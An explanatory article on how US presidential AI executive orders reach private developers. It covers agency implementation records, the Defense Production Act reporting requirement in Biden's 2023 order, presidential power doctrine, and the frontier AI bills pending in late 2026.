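# How federal AI executive orders are enforced, and when reporting requirements change what developers do

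## What an AI executive order is and how it reaches a private company

An executive order is a written instruction from the president of the United States to federal agencies. It has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute authorizes it. Presidents use executive orders to direct the government without waiting for Congress, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have issued orders on artificial intelligence since October 2023. Some of these orders concern developers, the companies that train and release AI models. A president who wants information from developers usually uses a reporting requirement, which is a duty to give the government specified information at set times or when a specified event occurs. Whether that duty changes what a developer does depends first on whether it binds the developer, and an executive order cannot bind a company by itself.

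An executive order binds federal officials. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court*, an attack on Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, starts from the point that executive orders, by their own terms, do not bind the public. Orders don't always cover the whole government either. When Trump told agencies in 2020 to publish lists of their AI uses, he exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulatory commissions.

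Most orders end with a few standard clauses. One requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law". If the president's instruction goes further than the statute, officials must therefore follow the statute, and the order adds nothing to the powers the agency already had. Government lawyers also cite the clause in court to argue that the order cannot have told anyone to break the law, though judges have not always accepted this. A related phrase makes an instruction depend on funding. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing AI models only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations", so the department had no duty to build them if Congress provided no funds.

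Another standard clause states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an agency ignores the president's instruction, a citizen or a rival company cannot sue under the order to make it comply. The clause does not prevent a company that receives an agency's demand from challenging it under the statute the agency relied on.

### From the president to a penalty

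An order that reaches a company does so through a federal agency. The president instructs the agency head, who uses a power that Congress has already granted, or a contract that the company has signed or wants to sign, to demand something of the company. A company that refuses faces whatever penalty the statute provides, or loses the contract, grant or license. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that wanted the White House to do more about AI, listed grants, contracts, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act among the powers already available. That act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense.

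One sentence in section 4.2(a) of Biden's 2023 order sets out nearly every step by which the order reaches a private company. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) reproduced the section in a line-by-line tracker of the order.

| Link in the chain | Words of section 4.2(a) |
|---|---|
| The agency | "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" |
| The existing power | "in accordance with the Defense Production Act" |
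| The company | "Companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models" |
| The demand | "information, reports, or records" |
| The penalty | None in the sentence; the Act itself makes willful refusal a crime |

The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. If the sentence had not referred to the Act, the secretary would still have had to ask, but the companies could have declined.

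Trump's order of June 2026 lacks that link. He told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain advanced models before release. He cited no power to compel developers to take part, and section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify what happens to a developer that stays out, and that agencies could use that gap to create incentives for joining. A developer that declines breaks no rule but may still worry about its next government contract, and that pressure is harder to trace than a fine.

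### The orders since 2023

The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists Trump's AI orders up to June 2026. The list below gives the main orders by date, including Biden's and the one Trump signed in September 2026.

- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It included the reporting requirement in section 4.2(a).
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Order 14110 on the first day of his second term.
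- January 23, 2025: Trump signed Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and, in the text that CustomsMobile reprints, told them to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.
- July 23, 2025: Order 14319, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set conditions for the language models that agencies buy.
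- December 11, 2025: Order 14365 took aim at state AI laws. It relied on potential lawsuits and funding cuts, with 90-day deadlines for agencies, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bid to Block State AI Rules Hits Deadline* (2026) reported.
- June 2, 2026: Order 14409 created the voluntary framework for government access to advanced models before release.
- September 29, 2026: Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official documents and communications. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that technology executives signed a separate accord alongside it.

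The September order is the clearest example of an order that binds only agencies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must use the new term in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old one. The new term covers the same technology that US law defines as AI, so developers' duties don't change. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one, which only Congress can change.

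### Whether agencies do what AI orders tell them

An executive order reaches a company only after a federal agency acts on it, and agencies had a poor record of carrying out the earliest AI orders. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) was the first systematic check of whether they had done so. It covered two orders from Trump's first term, one of February 2019 on American leadership in AI and one of December 2020 on trustworthy AI inside the government, and a statute, the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho read the three texts line by line and listed each instruction that a federal body "shall publish", "shall review" or "shall consider" something. This gave 45 requirements that were due. In October and November 2022 they searched the public record for evidence that the responsible body had carried out each one, and they gave the agency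 the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague.

| | Done | Could not confirm | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

(The published table has the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round, and the text gives 11 completed requirements where the percentages imply 12. The discussion in the paper makes clear which column is which.)

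The large middle column needs careful reading because Lawrence and colleagues could see only what agencies had made public, and an agency may have done the work without announcing it. They also counted every requirement equally, whether trivial or important. Still, several requirements were to publish something, and for those, the lack of a public record is close to proof that the agency didn't comply. Lateness is also easy to establish. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months late.

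The statute had the worst record of the three. The responsible offices met none of its four requirements with deadlines. There are too few items to rank statutes against orders, but the result is evidence against the idea that agencies neglect AI tasks merely because a president, rather than Congress, assigned them.

Lawrence and colleagues also followed two tasks across many agencies. One came from the 2019 order, which required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans that listed, among other things, the statutes that let them regulate AI. An agency that does not know its own powers can do little when a later order tells it to use them. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies that probably owed one had posted it. The Department of Health and Human Services had completed its plan properly and identified 11 statutes. The Department of Energy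 had written "None" in every section. The Department of Commerce, which Biden would assign to receive developers' reports a year later, had published no plan.

The second task was the public inventory of AI uses required by the 2020 order. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had published none. Some may have had no AI to list, but of the 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI, 23 had no inventory either. Published inventories could also be incomplete. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its facial recognition system for travelers, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system.

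The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reached a somewhat more favorable result a year later, with access to agency officials. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses, 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. GAO also found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had never told agencies which of them had to follow the guidance on regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues had asked for the same information and received no answer. GAO recommended that the office send out a list, but the office disagreed.

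Biden's 2023 order was better implemented than the earlier ones. It had clearer tasks, named officials and firm dates, and the White House published progress reports, which it had not done for the earlier orders. Stanford researchers divided the order into 150 requirements and checked the official claims against independent evidence. At 90 days, the White House listed 21 requirements then due as complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of them as fully done and eight as partly done or still under way, but found no independent evidence for the other two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of 69 requirements as complete and classed 11 as in progress and nine as unconfirmed.

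GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined from the same order. This result is less impressive than it seems, because GAO chose requirements with early deadlines and clear deliverables, such as convening a council, issuing guidance or reviewing hiring rules, which agencies are good at. GAO also counted a requirement as fully implemented even though it was finished late. A framework for approving new technologies for government cloud systems was due in January 2024 and came out on June 27. None of the 13 required an agency to obtain anything from an AI developer.

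Section 4.2(a), the requirement that did reach private companies, was among the hardest to check. The White House declared it complete in January 2024, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described a survey under the Defense Production Act that would require companies to share safety data on new models. Stanford HAI marked it only as in progress, because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to respond and because it would keep collecting and evaluating reports indefinitely. There are legitimate security reasons not to disclose this, but it made the order's requirements for companies much harder for outsiders to verify than its instructions for agencies to organize themselves.

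The evidence is thinner for Trump's second-term orders. In September 2025 GAO listed 94 AI requirements in force across the government but did not grade agencies' compliance, which leaves only a handful of individual deadlines to check. Trump's advisers produced the action plan required by Order 14179 in July 2025, around its deadline. Three provisions of Order 14365 were due on March 11, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on April 24 that agencies had neither completed nor announced them. One was central to the plan against the states. It required a Federal Trade Commission statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI models and when that law could override state laws.

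The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework under Order 14409. But it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Under the Stanford method, a White House statement is not sufficient proof, so the task would probably count as unconfirmed.

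### What the White House can do about a missed deadline

The White House has few formal remedies when an agency misses a deadline in an executive order. The order sets no fine for lateness, and its clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights keeps outsiders from suing over the delay. The president can dismiss a department head, but few people expect that over a late AI inventory. The remaining pressure is administrative. The Office of Management and Budget can raise the delay when it reviews the agency's budget request or draft rules, and White House staff can call meetings, demand progress reports and publish the results.

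There is some evidence that this sort of attention works. After the Stanford team released its findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one. Lawrence and colleagues noticed that all but one of the late-publishing agencies they knew of fell under the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gives OMB more authority over agencies' finances, and suggested that White House leverage might explain the pattern. The inference is reasonable but weak, since the agencies under that act are also the biggest and have the most staff to do the work. Congress, which had written the inventory requirement into a defense bill, also pressed agencies after the study by holding hearings and asking for regular updates.

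An agency without the right people cannot comply however hard the White House pushes, and Lawrence and colleagues regard this as the main problem. By one estimate they cite, about 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and fewer than 2 percent into government. The White House has staffing problems too. A study of 22,000 regulations found that vacant posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads delayed presidents' priority rules at the OMB office that reviews them.

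Agencies may also reasonably delay carrying out an order that might not last. Lawrence and colleagues could not rule out that officials put less effort into an order they expect the next president to cancel, and Trump signed the December 2020 order with seven weeks left in office. Biden's order also set deadlines that fell after his term ended. GAO found some as late as 540 days after signing, in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order.

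## What a president can and cannot do without a new law

An agency that carries out an AI order on time can still lose in court if neither the Constitution nor a statute gave the president the power he used. In the leading case, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, because a strike threatened to stop production. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed him to send the strikers back to work for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, and he did not use it. The steel companies sued and won because, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman authority to seize the mills.

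### Jackson's three categories and an invented licensing order

In the most influential opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), a concurrence, Justice Robert Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the same subject. Open Casebook's teaching text *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* describes Jackson's scheme as a common test of whether a president has exceeded his authority.

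- **Congress has authorized the act**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on circumstances more than on legal theory.
- **Congress has expressly or implicitly refused.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

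Jackson treated the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress. Three statutes, including the original Defense Production Act, already set out how the government could take over property or handle such a strike, and Truman had followed none of them. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes his warning that courts must examine "with caution" any claim to such conclusive power.

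If a president ordered every developer to get the commerce secretary's approval before releasing an AI model in the United States, his lawyers would first look for a statute that authorizes the order. No president has signed such an order. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) searched existing law for any power to track or license AI chips, the training of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) and the release of those models. They deliberately included weak candidates, such as the Atomic Energy Act and the laws on biological weapons. They concluded that a comprehensive system of that kind would almost certainly need new legislation.

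The existing statutes fall short in different ways. Some let the government collect information but give it no power to approve anything. The export rules require licenses, but only for exports, and they generally exempt published software, including open-source software. Contract conditions bind only companies that want the contract. The closest fit may be a Defense Production Act power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues write that a president could, in theory, use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. They call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the power, which no president has used since the end of the Cold War.

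If Congress had been silent, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers over the military and foreign relations. Those powers are strong when he decides how the armed forces use AI, but much weaker when an American company wants to sell a chatbot to American customers, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce. Truman relied on his role as commander in chief during a war and lost. Congress's silence helps a president most when it has long tolerated similar acts. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for example, the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because earlier presidents had often settled claims against foreign governments and Congress had accepted this. Presidents have no comparable history of licensing software releases inside the United States.

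A developer challenging the order would try to show that Congress had refused the power. An actual rejection would be stronger evidence than a failure to pass an AI law, since bills die for many reasons. When Congress wrote the Taft–Hartley Act, it considered and rejected a seizure power, and the justices counted that against Truman. If Congress voted down a bill requiring approval before release, a later order imposing the same requirement would look much like Truman's order.

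Some existing laws also expressly limit the powers they grant. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, gives the president no power over "informational materials" such as films and publications. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exclusion to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok. It is unsettled whether the exclusion also covers an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training.

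The invented order would therefore probably fail. An order that only demanded information would have a much stronger legal basis, because Congress has passed many laws that let agencies collect it.

### How clearly Congress must have spoken

Most real disputes involve a president who does have a statute, often an old and loosely worded one. When the claimed power is very large, the Supreme Court has been unwilling to find it in vague words. Under what lawyers call the major questions doctrine, the government must show "clear congressional authorization" for a power of great economic and political significance. It loses if it can offer only a phrase that might stretch far enough. The government lost all four of these cases:

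| Case | Words of the statute | Power the government claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Pushing the whole country away from coal power |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Canceling $430 billion of student debt |
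| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "regulate . . . importation" | Tariffs of any size on any country |

The 2026 case is the most relevant to AI because it concerned a president using an emergency law. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to tax imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA gives the president no power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that Congress had used nine verbs for what a president may do, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but had not mentioned tariffs or duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the half century since it was passed.

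The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether the case required the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and said it has no exception for emergency laws. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. In the main dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, Brett Kavanaugh argued for an exception in foreign affairs. In the student debt case, a majority had already refused to relax the doctrine for an emergency law. But no majority has decided how the doctrine applies when a president acts on foreign affairs or national security, and a president would almost certainly present an order on frontier AI in those terms.

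Gorsuch's opinion makes the votes even harder to predict. He listed earlier cases in which Kagan and Sotomayor had read broad statutes generously, and asked why they read IEEPA so narrowly. A president defending an AI order might hope to win votes both from justices who give expert agencies leeway under broad statutes and from justices who give presidents leeway in foreign affairs.

The law firm Venable, in *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), expects the ruling to shape how lower courts treat executive action generally. The ruling's direct effect on AI is limited because the Supreme Court declined to define everything that "regulate" covers, and its main arguments concerned taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Presidents can still use IEEPA to block or prohibit transactions involving foreign-owned property and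 to demand records about them.

The president's emergency economic powers require a foreign interest in the property being regulated and a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An American developer releasing its own model to American users may involve no foreign property. No president has read the word "regulate" to authorize a licensing system for such releases, either, and all six justices in the majority in the tariff case treated that kind of novelty as evidence against the tariffs.

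For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, telling judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned a statute that let officials put observers on fishing boats. Officials had read it as also letting them charge herring boat owners for the observers.

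When an official reads an old term such as "item" or "national defense" to cover some part of AI development, a judge may now give weight to the agency's expertise but need not adopt its reading. Agencies keep more freedom where Congress explicitly gave them discretion. The Defense Production Act's section on collecting information is worded that way. It covers whatever the president finds "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", although lawyers dispute how far the section reaches.

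### Limits on demands for information

Even when a statute clearly authorizes an agency to demand information, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts give the government more leeway when it requires plain facts. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it has been able to make sellers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a company must pass judgment on itself. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that manufacturers publicly declare that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in the Congo. Under that distinction, the amount of computing power used to train a model and its score on a test are facts, while a statement that the model threatens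 public safety is closer to a judgment the company makes about itself.

The objection to forced speech is also weaker when an agency keeps a company's report confidential. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the same court rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but left open whether the agency could publish them. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked a California requirement that online services assess how they might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. The judges objected that companies had to form and state opinions about harmful content.

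Publishing what companies report can also infringe their property rights in trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal confidential business information without legal authorization. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality. A president can't cancel either rule by executive order. He takes the least legal risk when he asks for facts and keeps them private. That arrangement is also the hardest for outsiders to check, as Stanford HAI found with Biden's reporting requirement.

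The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a procedural obstacle. An agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies must publish its plan, take comments for 60 days, and then seek OMB approval while the public gets another 30 days to comment. If the agency skips these steps, the Act bars penalties for not answering.

OMB's regulations make it difficult for an agency to avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act by keeping a request below ten companies, even though only a handful train frontier models. OMB presumes that a request to all or most of an industry reaches at least ten companies, and it treats a recurring duty in a general rule the same way. Intelligence activities and investigations of particular companies are exempt, and OMB can approve an emergency request for up to 180 days. Since OMB is part of the president's office, the Act is unlikely to stop a determined White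 House. It mainly adds delay and gives the public a chance to object.

### Why a court may never rule

A company usually challenges an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires most agencies to publish proposed rules for comment and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The comment requirement doesn't apply to rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. A 2018 law exempts export controls from the Act's provisions on court review as well. The president is not an "agency" under the Act, so a challenger has to sue the officials who carry out his order. A company that can't sue under the Act can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the powers granted by statute. The second argument rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass".

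Secrecy also helps the government in court. When officials base a decision on classified intelligence, a judge may read the material without the company's lawyers present, so the lawyers must answer evidence they haven't seen. Judges also tend to defer to the executive's predictions about national security. Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary access, already defines the models it covers by a classified threshold of cyber capability. If a later president made such a framework compulsory, a developer might struggle to argue that its model fell below the threshold.

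A plaintiff must also have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer facing a fine clearly has standing. A developer that joined a voluntary program because it worried about its next contract has a weaker claim, because a judge may decide that it chose to bear the cost. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists did not gain standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they could not show was coming. People who want stricter oversight usually have no standing. The companies with the best claims may prefer not to sue a government that buys their products and controls their exports.

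Some disputes over executive orders end before a court rules on them. Republican officials and industry groups had questioned whether Biden could lawfully use the Defense Production Act to collect reports from developers. Bullock and colleagues noted in July 2024 that nobody had yet sued. Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, and no court decided the question. When a company does sue, judges normally dismiss the case once the disputed order is no longer in force. In 2017 the Supreme Court threw out a judgment against one of Trump's travel bans because the relevant part of the ban had expired.

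The tariff litigation was quick by legal standards, but importers still paid the tariffs for about a year before the final ruling. The Supreme Court also threw out a federal district court win by two small businesses because they should have sued in the Court of International Trade. It could strike down the tariffs only because other businesses and twelve states had brought a parallel case there. An AI developer that waited a year for judgment would probably have replaced the disputed model by then. An early win might help only the company that sued, because *Trump v. CASA* (2025) limited judges' power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the case.

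### How easily a successor can undo an order

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, without giving notice, inviting comments or explaining the decision. Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

Actions that agencies take under an order can outlast it. A final regulation remains in force until the agency repeals it, usually through the same public process used to issue it and with reasons that a court will accept. A signed contract keeps its terms until it ends or the parties change it. The Commerce Department had not turned Biden's reporting requirement into a final regulation, so Trump had no regulation to repeal.

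It is much harder for Congress to take a power away from the president than for a president to revoke an order, a point Chief Justice Roberts made about IEEPA in the tariff case. Congress can end an emergency over the president's objection only by overriding his veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. A developer planning several years ahead therefore has to expect that the next president may revoke a duty created by order, and that a later president could restore it under the same statute.

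### Whether to use existing laws or wait for Congress

The main argument for using existing laws is speed. AI companies release new models every few months, and Congress rarely moves that fast. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Dangers have emerged before Congress has acted. In April 2026, the developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration then changed its position after months of dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Supporters of executive action can also argue that Congress wrote the defense and emergency laws broadly because it could not foresee every threat, so refusing to use them for a new technology would defeat their purpose.

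A president can also approve voluntary agreements among companies under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such agreements to share findings about dangerous capabilities or to agree on how fast to enlarge their training runs.

Informal pressure can work even faster. On December 3, 2026, the leaders of Trump's AI task force and company executives set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews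 are in January. Congress could hardly have passed and implemented a law in that time.

Those who say only Congress may create such duties object that a president acts quickly by skipping the vote that would justify them. In the tariff case, Roberts quoted Jackson's remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. There is also a practical worry that a president who can stretch an old statute to restrain careless developers can use the same reading against developers he dislikes, and so can his successors.

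Legislation also makes politicians decide in public which companies a duty covers, what happens to a company that refuses, and how it can appeal. A voluntary accord doesn't legally bind the companies that join it, and other companies have promised nothing. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, made that argument about independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that only legislation can require every company to accept them.

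Both sides think a president should almost never create a licensing program of that size without Congress, including Bullock and colleagues, who did the most to catalog existing powers. They disagree mainly about reports, tests and contract conditions. Here, those who would rely on existing law have the stronger case, because Congress has often let agencies collect information and set the terms of their purchases, and the tariff ruling does not threaten those powers. Their case for requiring approval before release was already weak in 2024, and the tariff ruling has weakened it further.

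### What the bills of late 2026 would add

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

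| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or outside use |
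| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three bills. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original on July 23, and Trahan, a Democrat, cosponsored it. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it provided for independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing risk. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk partly by scale: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party, since Maloy is a Republican.

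The MONITOR Act would create much the same duty as the invented licensing order, but Congress would have authorized it, which would put the president at the strongest point of Jackson's scheme. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Even under a statute, a developer could argue that the government may not require permission before publication, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether model weights get the same protection.

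Congress can also attach penalties to a new duty and give injured people a right to sue, whereas a president can use only the penalties in existing law. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which no president could do by order. A president also could not place government evaluators inside a company that refused them, unless a statute gave him the power. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models under agreements with developers, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

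Congress could also override state AI laws, which a president cannot do by order. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would. People who otherwise want federal rules disagree about overriding state laws. Bullock called the Great American AI Act, an earlier proposal, the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

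The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt models, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, under Democratic control. Even if it passed in the first weeks of that Congress, most of its requirements would not apply until the second half of 2028.

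## Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

The bills of late 2026 would create reporting powers specifically for AI. Biden had no such law in 2023, so his executive order used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law. His order remains the only federal attempt to compel reports from AI developers. The power he used outlasted the order but is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

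### The parts of the Act still in force

The original Act had seven titles. Congress let four of them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those four had let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes the three that remain:

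- **Title I** lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for defense needs and put them ahead of other work.
- **Title III** lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of critical goods.
- **Title VII** contains the definitions and a set of general powers, including the power to collect information.

Presidents have mostly used the Act to buy things. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to prioritize vaccine contracts and finance makers of medical supplies. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020. In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms.

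Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers relied only on the power in Title VII to collect information. Covered companies had to answer the government's questions, but they did not have to sell it anything, change a model or delay a release.

### What section 705 lets the government demand

Section 705 of the Act, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* (50 U.S.C. 4555), lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. He may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and property, and take sworn testimony. Read literally, the section would let officials inspect a data center, although Biden asked only for written information.

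The information the President demands must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Act. In December 2003 Congress added a sentence specifying that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Most of the legal argument about AI reports is over how broadly to read that sentence.

Section 705 also requires the president to issue regulations with two safeguards. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The second safeguard could matter more now than in 2024, because a developer that has already given its test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under a voluntary agreement could argue that section 705 doesn't allow another office to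 demand the same results.

Willfully refusing to answer is a crime under the section, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. The fine is negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, but executives would take the prison term seriously. Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, so an honest mistake or a reasonable misreading of the question is not a crime.

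The government has stronger tools than the fine. It can serve a subpoena and, if the company ignores it, ask a federal district court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the court is in contempt, and judges can set contempt fines high enough to hurt it financially. Section 706 of the Act also lets the government ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to. Separately, a general federal law makes knowingly false statements to the government punishable by up to five years in prison.

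If a company requests confidential treatment for information it submits under the Act, officials may not publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to report. The section doesn't specify whether passing a report to another agency counts as disclosure.

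Section 705 does not let the government act on what it learns from the reports. If a report described a model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent, officials would need another law to stop the model's release.

### Section 4.2 of Biden's order

Section 4.2(a) of Order 14110 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Companies developing potential dual-use foundation models had to supply information "on an ongoing basis", and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A computing cluster is a set of machines linked closely enough to train a single model.

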